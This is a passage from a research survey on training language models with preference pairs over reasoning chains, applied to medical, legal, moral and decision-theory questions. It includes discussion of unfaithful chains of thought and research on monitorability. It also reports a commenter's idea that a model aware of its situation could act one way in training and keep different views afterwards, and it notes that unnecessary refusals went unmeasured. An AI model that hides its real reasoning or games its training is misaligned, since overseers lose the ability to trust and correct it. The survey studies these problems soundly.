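Yang and colleagues trained three specialist models from the same starting point. The knowledge specialist learned by imitation and the reasoning specialist by the checkpoint method. Only the safety specialist used DPO, to learn when to refuse a request or admit uncertainty. They then merged the three into a student model. The student generated its own responses, and training moved its probabilities for every token towards those of the specialist assigned to the prompt. A final stage of training on general and mathematical data restored any abilities the student had lost.

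The finished model averaged 84.1% on six public medical benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from. On responses more than 2.5 times its usual length, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 18% for the original model. This fits the idea that its extra steps make progress, but new training data, imitation and merging could also explain it. The evaluation did not include a comparison with ordinary GRPO, and clinicians did not grade the chains. Benchmark accuracy is also a limited guide to practice, as Ren and colleagues found a pronounced gap between models' exam scores and their accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data.

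Intern-Med's data could have supplied preference pairs for reasoning too. To prepare the imitation data, a teacher model wrote two chains for each question, one reasoning directly from the evidence and the other re-examining its first intuition, and a selector model kept the better one. Because the same model wrote both chains, pairing them would have avoided the difference in writers that makes RACE-Align's results harder to interpret.

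### Reasoning about medical images

If a model misreads a scan, its reasoning can be sound but start from a finding that isn't there. *KEPO* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) covers questions about medical images, such as MRI scans. Its name stands for Knowledge-Enhanced Preference Optimization, but the method uses group-based reinforcement learning with help from a larger teacher model rather than chosen and rejected pairs.

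When a sampled response earns a high enough reward, the teacher model also provides its probabilities for each token, and training moves the smaller model towards them. Failed responses get no such guidance, because the teacher's probabilities may be unreliable after a flawed opening. If every response to a question fails, the teacher is given the correct answer and writes a hint. The smaller model then generates new responses with the hint and the answer in its prompt, and any successful ones join the training group.

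The developers trained a two-billion-parameter model on 600 questions about MRI scans and tested it on seven other types of image, including X-rays, skin photographs and microscope slides. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its average accuracy on those seven types was 68.0% before training, 73.7% after GRPO and 78.0% after KEPO. The table shows what each part contributed.

| Teacher's token guidance | Without hints | With hints |
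|---|---|---|
| On all responses | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| On successful responses only | 75.2 | 78.0 |

The hints helped in both rows. The benefit of limiting the guidance to successful responses is less certain, since a half-point difference on 2,100 test questions could easily be chance. The improvement did not extend to ultrasound images, where accuracy hardly changed from its level before training.

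These results show that training on one type of image can improve answers about others, but Yang and colleagues measured only accuracy. The hints may harm the reasoning, because the model writes some of its training chains after seeing the answer. In Kang and colleagues' legal experiments, training on chains that a teacher wrote backwards from the judgment made the model less responsive to changes in decisive facts.

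*ClinCoT* (2026) is closer to the pair-based methods. It applies preference optimization to reasoning about particular regions of an image, aiming to tie each intermediate claim to visible evidence of disease. Its reported improvements are in answering questions and writing reports.

### What clinicians have graded

Very few studies have clinicians grade the reasoning, and fewer connect those grades to preference pairs. The most ambitious is probably *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025), which describes MedFound, a 176-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained it to imitate physicians' diagnostic reasoning and then aligned it with clinical practice. Ren and colleagues report that the alignment step used DPO. The developers' human evaluation covered eight clinical measures, including diagnostic reasoning. But MedFound was also trained on a large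 body of medical text and real patient records, so it is hard to tell from grades of the finished system what the preference stage contributed.

Clinicians have also graded models trained in other ways. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), three clinicians of different seniority evaluated Deep-DxSearch's reasoning on 110 cases. The model was trained with reinforcement learning to search medical sources, and the clinicians preferred its help to DeepSeek-R1's. The evaluation is useful evidence about a system that can show its sources, but it doesn't compare training on pairs with other training methods.

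Blind grading can still mislead if the developers choose the cases badly. Two physicians compared the reasoning of *MedGuideX* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter model, with GPT-5's on 30 cases. Both models had diagnosed every case correctly, which helped keep accuracy from influencing the grades. But the selection also favoured cases where MedGuideX's reasoning already looked better and ran to at least 500 characters, so the physicians' preferences can't establish which model generally reasons better.

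Physicians have worked on preference data as well as evaluation. *ClinAlign* includes 7,034 preference examples that physicians verified while refining the criteria for a good response. These examples concern open-ended medical responses, not the reasoning chains behind them, so they don't test whether a model can learn better clinical reasoning from pairs.

RACE-Align is the only one of these studies in which people trained in the field graded the same model's chains before training, after imitation and after DPO. It used five graders, 100 questions and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the main gains were in applying the theories of traditional Chinese medicine. There is no comparable test of conventional clinical reasoning.

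## Ethics, safety rules and decision theory: training the principles a model argues from

A court can settle when a limitation period starts, and later tests can often confirm a diagnosis, but nothing comparable settles whether a soldier may kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 answer this question using three ethical theories. Its utilitarian answer, which judged the act by its results, was to kill him, while its answers based on duty (deontology) and good character (virtue ethics) were to spare him. All three arguments may be competent, so a developer who wants to mark one as chosen needs a standard from outside the arguments.

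### Who sets the standard

One option is to write a policy and have a judge model apply it. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own responses against a list of principles. The model then generates pairs of responses, and a separate model trained on the same principles picks the better one in each pair.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that forbids helping with violence and fraud, and also forbids giving legal advice that reasonably requires a licensed practitioner. A judge applying this policy strictly could therefore prefer a refusal to the sound reasoning chain on the limitation question.

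A developer can instead name an ethical theory, but someone still has to work out what the theory implies in each case. An and Du left this to Claude, so their "utilitarian" label refers to the answer Claude chose when prompted to reason as a utilitarian. Many utilitarians would spare the wounded man, because an army that kills prisoners and the wounded makes its enemies more likely to do the same.

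The third source is expert judgement, as in LMCA, a benchmark described by Anthropic in which experts rate arguments about decision theory, philosophy and the risks of advanced AI. Experts can rate an argument without verifying its conclusion. Such ratings would suit preference pairs well, since two chains with the same conclusion can get different ratings, but LMCA is designed to measure models and isn't a set of training pairs. Experts may also find arguments for their own side more convincing.

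### Reasons for refusing

Hu and colleagues wanted models to refuse harmful requests because of what makes the requests harmful. They suspected that existing models mostly react to surface cues. To test this, they switched off the attention heads (components that carry information between words) whose activity best separated right from wrong answers to common-sense questions. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on those questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 100% to 99.6%.

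This shows that the model can refuse without those heads. It leaves open whether hard cases need reasoning, because the harmful requests came from standard collections and were easy to distinguish from the ordinary factual questions used for comparison.

Hu and colleagues built their training data from 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones that already had answers. GPT-4o wrote a chain of reasoning from each question to its answer. For a harmful request, the chain had to identify what was harmful and explain why the model should refuse. For an ordinary one, it had to explain why the request was safe and then work towards the answer. GPT-4o was therefore justifying answers it had been given, a practice that made Kang and colleagues' legal model less responsive to changed facts.

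Hu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on these chains still sometimes paired correct reasoning with a harmful answer, or bad reasoning with a safe one. These mismatches made up about 15% of failures. Ordinary DPO handles them poorly because it uses a single label for the whole response.

Their method starts by having the fine-tuned model write five responses to each harmful request. GPT-4o scores the reasoning, the answer and the whole response from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and two responses form a pair if their overall scores are far enough apart. If $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the weights and the loss are

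$$w_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}} + d_{\text{answer}}}, \qquad w_{\text{answer}} = \frac{d_{\text{answer}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}} + d_{\text{answer}}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{reasoning}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + w_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right is a DPO loss over that part alone. Suppose the rejected response scores 0.2 for its reasoning and 0.9 for its answer, and the chosen one scores 0.1 for both. The differences are −0.1 and −0.8, so the reasoning gets a weight of 0.11 and the answer 0.89. Most of the correction goes to the answer, even if the chain is many times longer.

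When the chosen response has the more harmful reasoning, the formula can give the reasoning a negative weight. For example, differences of +0.2 and −0.8 give weights of −0.33 and 1.33. The negative weight correctly reverses the preference between the two chains, but the reversed update gets stronger as the model learns the preference, whereas an ordinary DPO update weakens. Hu and colleagues did find that the loss was more stable when they scaled both weights down, to a fifth in most runs.

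They tested the models on harmful requests from 44 categories, both in plain wording and in 20 reworded forms. The table shows the average percentage of requests that drew a harmful response.

| Model | Fine-tuned on refusals | Fine-tuned on refusals with reasons | DPO without reasons | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.3 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
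| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Adding reasons to the fine-tuning data helped every model, and helped the two weakest greatly. The benefit of reasons in the preference stage is harder to judge, because DPO on pairs without reasons had already brought the rate down to 1% on the newer Llama models, and it used different preference data from the weighted version.

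Hu and colleagues also compared weighted and plain DPO on the same reasoned pairs, using Llama 3.1 8B. The rates were 0.81% with weighting and 1.83% without. Nearly four-fifths of that difference comes from one of the five test groups, where plain DPO's results varied widely, so the weighting may matter less than the averages suggest.

General reasoning ability did not replace this kind of training. Phi-4-reasoning, a model built for hard reasoning problems, gave harmful responses to 47% of the requests.

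The trained models may refuse harmful requests without applying a principle. When Hu and colleagues led the 3B model to skip its written reasoning in one test, its rate of harmful responses rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%. They rightly count this as robustness, but it also means that the refusals don't depend on the reasons the model writes. Learning to write those reasons may still have changed how the model recognises harm.

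A model that had learned to apply the policy would also answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The fine-tuning data included reasons for answering ordinary questions, but the preference pairs all came from harmful requests, even though their source also includes harmless requests that sound similar. The main check on usefulness was MMLU, a broad knowledge test, which would miss most unnecessary refusals. A model that had learned to refuse whatever sounds dangerous could have done just as well on these tests.

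The judge, GPT-4o, also adds some noise. When Hu and colleagues reworded its instructions, the old and new scores correlated at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for reasoning, so it applied the policy much less consistently to a model's reasoning than to its answers.

### Rewarding a moral theory

An and Du used reinforcement learning rather than pairs. They started from 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions, and kept the 171 on which Claude's three theories did not all agree. They used the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing, and trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, for each theory.

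A response earned a reward of 3 points for choosing the action with the theory's label, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was on a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

| Response | Choice | Keywords | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled action, no keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Labelled action, seven keywords | 3 | 2 | 5 |
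| Other action, seven keywords | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear choice, seven keywords | −3 | 2 | −1 |

An and Du set the cap so that vocabulary could never make up for the wrong choice. However, GRPO scores each response relative to its group of four. If all four choose the labelled action, their rewards differ only because of their keywords. As the model gets better at choosing, training therefore increasingly rewards vocabulary alone. No part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning supports the choice.

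The test did not have this problem because it counted only choices and its prompts did not name any theory. An and Du report an alignment score for each of the three theories, and the scores add up to 1.

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained towards utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained towards deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

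Training towards virtue ethics never improved on the starting score of 0.586. An and Du's explanation is that the model already leaned that way.

These scores are easy to misread. A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice in 96% of dilemmas. If $s_f$ is the share of theory $f$'s labelled actions that the model chose, the score is

$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{g} e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

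and a small constant $\tau$ turns modest differences into large ones. With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, shares of 72%, 30% and 34% would produce exactly the utilitarian model's three scores. The original model's lean towards virtue would then be a lead of only ten percentage points, or about five dilemmas out of 50. Since two shares can't differ by more than 100 points, the published scores imply that this lead was at most about 25 points whatever the value of $\tau$.

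That makes the explanation for virtue ethics less convincing, because the model had plenty of room to move further. Claude's virtue labels may be harder to learn, because judging what an act shows about someone's character takes more interpretation than judging how many people it harms.

The other two models did change their choices on dilemmas they had not seen, so they learned more than a vocabulary, but it is unclear how much more. An and Du picked each model's best result during training by its score on the test dilemmas, which overstates the gains, and the deontological model got worse after the halfway point of training.

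Part of the shift might also come from the model following a simpler rule than the theory. By An and Du's count, the first of the two listed actions is labeled deontological 74.7% of the time, often because it is a refusal to do something drastic. A model could match most of those labels by picking the first action listed or the one that does less.

A better test would change the wounded soldier example so that his injuries prevent him from ever fighting again. This would remove the utilitarian case for killing him but leave the duty not to kill him unchanged. A model that reasons from consequences should then switch to sparing him, while one that has learned to pick the ruthless option would probably still choose to kill him.

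### A shift that nobody labelled

*MoralReason* aimed to change a model's principles. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), rewarding the actions of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed its principles as a side effect.

In each game, Kimi faced a copy of itself, and both chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 1 point each, and if both defected, they got nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator got 2 points, or 10 in some versions, and the cooperator lost 1.

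Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself should therefore defect, because its choice cannot affect what the copy does. Under the main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent's choice counts as evidence of what the copy will choose, so cooperating can be the better choice.

The experimenters sampled 16 responses to each of 32 prompts and scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, for an average of 7/15, or 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, for an average of 24/15, or 1.6. With these payoffs, defectors score 17/15 more than cooperators in every mixed group, so training favours defection until no responses cooperate, and the average payoff falls towards zero.

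There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies algorithms that learn the value of each action when rewards also depend on the agent's overall policy. These algorithms can settle only on a policy whose actions are all still optimal after the environment responds to it. Against a copy, the only such policy is to defect. Kimi was trained with a different kind of algorithm, but that algorithm has the same tendency because it also compares actions while holding the copies' behaviour fixed.

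The defection that training produced is therefore unsurprising. More interestingly, Kimi's stated views also changed. When asked which decision theory is correct, it named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before, over 1,000 samples. It called cooperation with a copy irrational in 18 of 20 samples, up from 0 of 20.

The experimenters also used DTBench, a set of decision theory questions from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It has 130 questions about a model's attitudes. Kimi's answers moved from the evidential to the causal side on 24 of them and the other way on 2.

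Nobody had labelled any reasoning as good or bad, and the prompts didn't mention decision theory, cooperation or defection. But reinforcement learning changes the probability of the whole response, including its reasoning. In the published samples, an early response includes the argument that defecting gives a better outcome whatever the copy does, but ends in cooperation on the grounds that copies will choose alike. A late response includes the same argument for defecting and rejects the one for cooperating. Rewarding defection probably rewarded the argument that usually came before it.

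Only 3 of the 24 answers that moved towards the causal theory concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, so Kimi had not just memorised a move in one game. The benchmark gives much weaker support for a change in abstract views, because only 3 of the 24 answers were to abstract questions, and both answers that moved the other way were to abstract questions too.

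Kimi's new position also depended on the wording of the question. Users of LessWrong, an online forum, tend to favour cooperating with copies. Yet when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game, Kimi answered no 20 times out of 20, both before and after training. The responses suggest that it reasoned its way into agreeing with the forum. A settled principle would not depend on the wording in this way. One reader of the post doubted that such answers reveal a single view at all, since a model may just give users the answers it predicts they want.

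A commenter on Redwood Research's blog raised another doubt about how far such training carries over. A model that understands its situation could reason that its choices are evidence about its copies after training but not during it. It could then defect in training without giving up evidential decision theory. Kimi's answers suggest that at least some of the shift carries over, though the games were far simpler and more uniform than a commercial model's training.

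### Fixing contested views

One objection to training on moral or philosophical reasoning is that it takes sides in disputes that people have not settled, and a model with millions of users then repeats one side's arguments. An and Du acknowledge that their three theories are all Western. A written policy has the same problem, made worse because it can look neutral.

Training on answers alone doesn't avoid this. Kimi's developers could have run those games for some ordinary commercial purpose and shifted its philosophy without noticing. Models already express views that nobody seems to have chosen. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal survey, found that the major models all gave the same answers to several puzzles that still divide philosophers, and suggests that their training text may be one cause.

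Training on answers alone also does not determine which principle a model learns. Anthropic described an experiment in which two models were trained on identical preferences between cheeses. Before that, one had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to America. Each model then applied the value from its documents in other situations.

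Writing the reasons into the training data lets outsiders read and dispute them, provided the developer publishes the pairs or the policy. It may also work better. Anthropic reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough for its Claude models, and that its best methods included teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others. But deliberate training can push a view much further than an accident would, so although answer-only training carries the same kind of risk, the risks may not be equal.

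Some of the dispute is avoidable, because people who disagree about which decision theory is right can still agree on what each one recommends in a given case. According to Epoch AI, DTBench separates its 130 attitude questions from 407 with objectively correct answers.

Preference pairs that stay within one ethical theory follow the same division. The rejected chain might give a utilitarian argument about the wounded soldier without considering the people he might later shoot, and a philosopher of any school could label that pair. The method would not work where a theory's own supporters disagree, as utilitarians do about whether to judge single acts or general rules.

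## Telling changed logic from changed wording

Training on pairs of reasoning chains can change the answers a model gives, the reasoning it writes, or the reasoning its answers depend on. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a model that used to count the limitation period from the date the contract was signed might learn to write "the period runs from the breach" but still give the same answer as before. Another might learn to answer correctly but keep writing bad reasons.

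Answers are the easiest to check. The trained model should get more new questions right, and this improvement should hold when the developer repeats the training with other random seeds. But scores can rise for reasons unrelated to logic. Much of the gain on science questions in Ubukata's *D-CoT* came from the model finishing more of its responses. When questions have two possible answers, a model can also score higher by choosing the more common answer more often.

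If the written reasoning has changed, a reader who ignores the wording should find different rules or inferences in it. Longer chains, tidier headings and more of a field's vocabulary can all be mistaken for better reasoning, and An and Du's reward for moral reasoning even gave credit for vocabulary directly. Comparing chains that reach the same answer keeps graders from favouring a chain just because its answer is right.

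The answer's dependence on the chain is the hardest to establish, because readers can't see it in the text. Even when the chain and answer agree, the model may have settled on "in time" first and written the chain to fit. Kang and colleagues' test, which changed one decisive fact in each legal case, is good evidence that a model's conclusions respond to the facts. But the model could have taken the fact straight from the question without using the chain.

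A chain may affect the answer without explaining it. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), reasoning text is important in producing the answer, and people can sometimes read it as logical steps, but it does not faithfully explain the model's computation. For example, the word "breach" in a chain might make a model more likely to answer "in time" because of a learned association. The answer would then depend on the text but not on the rule that the text expresses.

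### Editing the chain

The direct way to test whether a model depends on its reasoning chain is to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) did this with twelve models. GPT-4 altered each question and wrote a chain for both versions. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, and the chain for the new question points to the opposite answer. The tested model then received the original question with the Neptune chain. If it relied on the chain, its answer should have switched from no to yes.

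They measured two effects. If $q$ and $c$ are the original question and chain, and $q'$ and $c'$ are the altered ones, then

$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{Acc}(q, c) - \text{Acc}(q, c'), \qquad \text{direct effect} = \text{Acc}(q, c) - \text{Acc}(q', c)$$

where Acc is accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time with the original chain and 60% with the altered one has an indirect effect of 30 points. A large indirect effect means that the answer depends heavily on the chain, and a large direct effect means that it depends heavily on the question.

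GPT-4 changed its answer only about 30% of the time when reasoning steps were altered. On GSM8K maths problems, its indirect effect was 21 points, compared with 56 for ChatGPT, a weaker model. Paul and colleagues read the responses and found that GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as mistakes and wrote correct ones. A low score can therefore mean that a model ignores its chain or that it reads the chain critically, and a high score can mean that it follows even faulty steps. Interpreting either score requires reading the completions.

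Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning, which would be a concern for anyone who uses preference training. On GSM8K, the base version of Llama 2 7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points, while the chat version, which had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, had an effect of 1.4. However, the two versions differ in more than that stage, and ChatGPT, which had similar training, scored 57.8 in the same test.

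Chance also affects these results, because a model can give a different answer on a second attempt from the same chain. A fair test therefore needs a baseline from rerunning the unedited chain. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) released a filtering method that makes intervention estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

### Training the answer to follow the chain

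Paul and colleagues also tried to increase dependence through training. Their method, FRODO, uses two small models. The first learns to write the chain by imitation and then by DPO, with sound chains as the chosen responses and counterfactual or irrelevant ones as the rejected. A counterfactual chain here is one that leads to a different answer.

The second model receives the question and a chain and gives the answer. Its training combines three losses. One rewards the right answer after a sound chain. Another rewards the wrong answer after a counterfactual chain, so the signature chain should produce "out of time". The third is a margin loss, meant to make the right answer score higher after the sound chain than after the counterfactual one. Together they teach the model to draw the conclusion the reasoning supports, but the model may also follow a mistake in the chain that it could have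 caught.

The table shows average accuracy on four question-answering tasks for models with 770 million parameters, and the indirect effect on two of those tasks for models with three billion.

| Version | Accuracy | Indirect effect, StrategyQA | Indirect effect, QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of sound chains | 66.6 | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 71.6 | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without DPO on the chains | 69.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
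| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 68.5 | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 68.8 | 36.2 | 30.6 |

On StrategyQA, the answer model's losses account for much of the increase in the answers' dependence on the reasoning chains. DPO on the chains added about two points of accuracy, but the study has no evidence that DPO made answers depend more on the chains. Producing better reasoning and using it seem to be separate skills, and FRODO trained them separately.

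Later methods pursue the same goal within one model. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) describes a version of DPO for models that take images as well as text. It keeps the preferred answer fixed and compares a good chain with a corrupted one. By the chain rule of probability, the comparison splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(c_w, a \mid x)}{\pi(c_l, a \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(c_w \mid x)}{\pi(c_l \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(a \mid x, c_w)}{\pi(a \mid x, c_l)}$$

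The last term measures how much more likely the answer $a$ is after the good chain $c_w$ than after the corrupted chain $c_l$. The method keeps ordinary DPO on whole responses and adds a DPO-style loss on this term.

Whether this makes reasoning more faithful depends on how the chain is corrupted. "In time" doesn't follow from the signature chain, so it is right to train the model to assign it a lower probability there. But it does follow from the grace-year chain, so if that is the corrupted chain, the added loss makes the model less likely to reach the conclusion its own text supports. A developer who wants answers to depend on reasoning should use corruptions that change which answer follows.

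*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for chains that are informative about the model's own output. The reward uses mutual information, which here is how much knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the output, and it needs no labels or judge. Reasoning became easier to monitor in all three models whose chains had become less readable or less revealing. In models without that damage, the chain became more relevant to the final answer. This reward should help make the answer depend on the chain, but it does nothing to make the chain sound, because the signature chain is just as informative about "out of time" as the sound chain is about "in time".

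*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tests which steps an answer needs, removes the rest and fine-tunes models on 1,229 of the shortened chains. This suits repetitive maths solutions, but in law it could remove important steps. For example, a careful lawyer checks whether the parties agreed to suspend the limitation period, though usually they didn't. When they didn't, the answer is the same without the check, so a filter based only on that case's answer would treat the step as unnecessary.

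Training only the reasoning chain does not guarantee that a model's behaviour will change to match. In 2026, researchers applied DPO only to the reasoning of two specially trained models, and behaviour followed the changed reasoning in one model but not the other.

### Right answers after the wrong trace

Higher accuracy after training on reasoning chains doesn't prove that the model has learned the logic in them. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two go together in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A program can check every reasoning step in these mazes, which it can't do for a legal argument.

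Researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from solutions alone. Others also learned from a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. A third group learned from swapped traces, where each maze kept its correct solution but was paired with another maze's trace. The researchers later ran a smaller version of the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, with 50,000 mazes and the traces written out in words.

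All the models in the table trained on one type of maze. The figures are the percentage of test mazes solved.

| Model and training data | Same type | Long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, solutions only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
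| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

For the small models, traces from the wrong maze helped about as much as correct ones, although none of the traces these models then wrote were valid. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller dataset, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%.

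Training on correct traces didn't guarantee correct reasoning either. In another run, small models trained on correct traces solved some mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. On the longest of these, only 51.8% of the correct solutions came with a valid trace, compared with 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty. In about 8% of responses from the table's small model trained on correct traces, the trace obeyed every rule of the search but the model then gave a different path from the one it had found, a form of unfaithful reasoning that a program can detect.

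For Qwen3-8B, correct traces beat swapped ones on all five maze types tested, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five. These results seem to differ from the others, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. Training on swapped traces did greatly improve on the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of mazes of the training type, but so did training on solutions alone. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format.

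The experiments show that training on reasoning traces can make a model more accurate without teaching it the reasoning. They are weaker evidence about chains in ordinary language. A model trained from scratch on coordinates starts with no knowledge of what a trace means, while a pretrained model already connects "six years from 1 March 2019" with a date and may therefore be more likely to use what it writes. The Qwen traces were in English, but they followed a fixed template for adding and closing cells, unlike an argument about a statute. The training used imitation and reinforcement learning, not preference pairs.

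An invalid trace may still affect the solution. The check was strict enough that a single bad operation could invalidate a trace thousands of tokens long. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't test whether editing the traces changed the solutions, and a claim about whether the solutions depend on the traces would need that test.

### A test for the limitation question

Suppose a developer has trained a model on pairs in which a lawyer preferred sound reasoning chains about limitation to unsound ones, and wants to know whether the model's legal logic has changed. The developer can compare it with the starting model and two others. A model trained on the same questions with the reasoning removed shows how much the answers alone can teach. A model trained on pairs of equally sound chains, in which one reads better, shows the effect of style. The developer should train each version several times with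 different seeds.

The sound rule and the shortcuts should give different answers to the test questions. In the table, the companies signed on 1 February 2018, and the breach came on 1 March 2019 unless the case gives another date. Each question states the governing rule, which is six years from the breach except in case D.

| Case | Sound reasoning | Always count from signature | Signature plus a grace year | Always count from breach |
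|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Claim filed on 1 June 2024 | In time | Out | In time | In time |
| B. Claim filed on 15 February 2025 | In time | Out | Out | In time |
| C. Breach on 1 June 2018, claim filed on 1 September 2024 | Out | Out | In time | Out |
| D. Law counts from delivery on 1 May 2018, claim filed on 1 September 2024 | Out | Out | In time | In time |
| E. Claim filed on 1 June 2023 | In time | In time | In time | In time |

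Cases A and B aren't enough, because a model that had merely learned to say "in time" more often would pass both. A breach can't come before the contract, so whenever counting from breach and counting from signature give different answers, the breach rule gives "in time". That model would fail C and D, and a model that always said "out of time" would fail E. A model that had learned to look for the word "breach" instead of reading the rule would also fail D.

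The developer should write about 200 such sets, with different parties, dates and wording, and count a set as passed only when all five answers are right. Random guessing would pass about one set in 32, or six of the 200, but would get half of the individual questions right. If a model passed half the sets, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

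To test whether the answer depends on a reasoning step, an evaluator can take a sound chain that the trained model wrote for case A, cut it off just before the starting date, insert "the period runs from signature", and have the model complete it ten times. The model may follow the edit and answer "out of time", correct the step by objecting that the law counts from the breach, or answer "in time" without mentioning the edit. Only the last response suggests that the answer didn't depend on the step. A capable model will often object because the question states the rule. It has less reason to object in cases where the date of breach is open to argument, perhaps because the seller missed two deliveries.

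The same chain also needs an edit that changes only its wording, such as "time starts when a party breaks the contract". If 70% of answers switch after the change of meaning and 10% after the rewording, the 60-point difference depends on meaning. Without the rewording, a model that switches its answer after any edit to its chain would look faithful.

The next test uses fields that the training data never covered. A warranty may run from delivery rather than order, a tax appeal period from the date of a notice, and the waiting period before a new drug from the last dose of the old one. If each question states its rule, the test measures how well the model applies rules rather than what it knows. Improvement in these fields would suggest that the model has learned to look for the event that starts the time period. If it improves only on contract claims, that would suggest it has learned something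 narrower, which may still be enough for a law firm.

The FRODO paper reports a test of this sort, with training on one set of questions and testing on another. Models trained to imitate sound chains reached 67.6% accuracy in one case and 53.2% in the other, while FRODO reached 69.4% and 56.2%. The test questions had yes-or-no answers, so 56.2% is not far above guessing.

At least two lawyers should then grade the written chains without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The developer should draw the chains at random from cases that every version answered in the same way, and give them all the same layout. Answers to broad questions about quality can depend on taste, and the annotators of European Court of Human Rights cases barely agreed on how comprehensive the reasoning was. The developer should instead ask the graders which event the chain treats as the start of the period,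 whether each rule has a real source, and whether each conclusion follows. Including a few grace-year chains, which rely on an invented rule, would show whether the graders catch it.

A final check is to count each type of error per thousand responses, before and after training. Useful categories are a wrong starting event, an invented rule, an arithmetic error, a conclusion that doesn't follow, and no usable answer. If the training changed the legal logic, wrong starting events should become much rarer while arithmetic errors stay roughly as common. Each type's share of the errors after training isn't enough to show this. Paul and colleagues found that 40% of the errors in their DPO model's chains were invalid steps and 56% were unnecessary ones, but without the same breakdown for imitation alone, we can't tell what DPO changed.

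Valmeekam and colleagues counted errors before and after giving a small model further training with reinforcement learning. The model had first been trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes. After the further training, it solved more mazes of every type. The share of malformed traces fell from 31.1% to 21.7%, but the share whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the search's open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. Entirely valid traces fell from 39.7% to 32.8%. The answers and the form of the traces therefore improved while the search they described got worse. A count of first errors can hide later ones, so fixing malformed traces could expose other faults, but that can't account for a rise of 22 points.

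The developer should decide how to read the results before seeing them. If lawyers prefer the new chains but the model passes no more sets than the style control, the training mostly changed wording. If it passes more sets and makes fewer errors about the starting event, its logic has probably changed. If it improves in these ways but its answers don't change when its chain is edited, it may have learned the rule without using its written reasoning to apply it, and a lawyer would have to check its answers some other way.

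### Whether to train on reasoning at all

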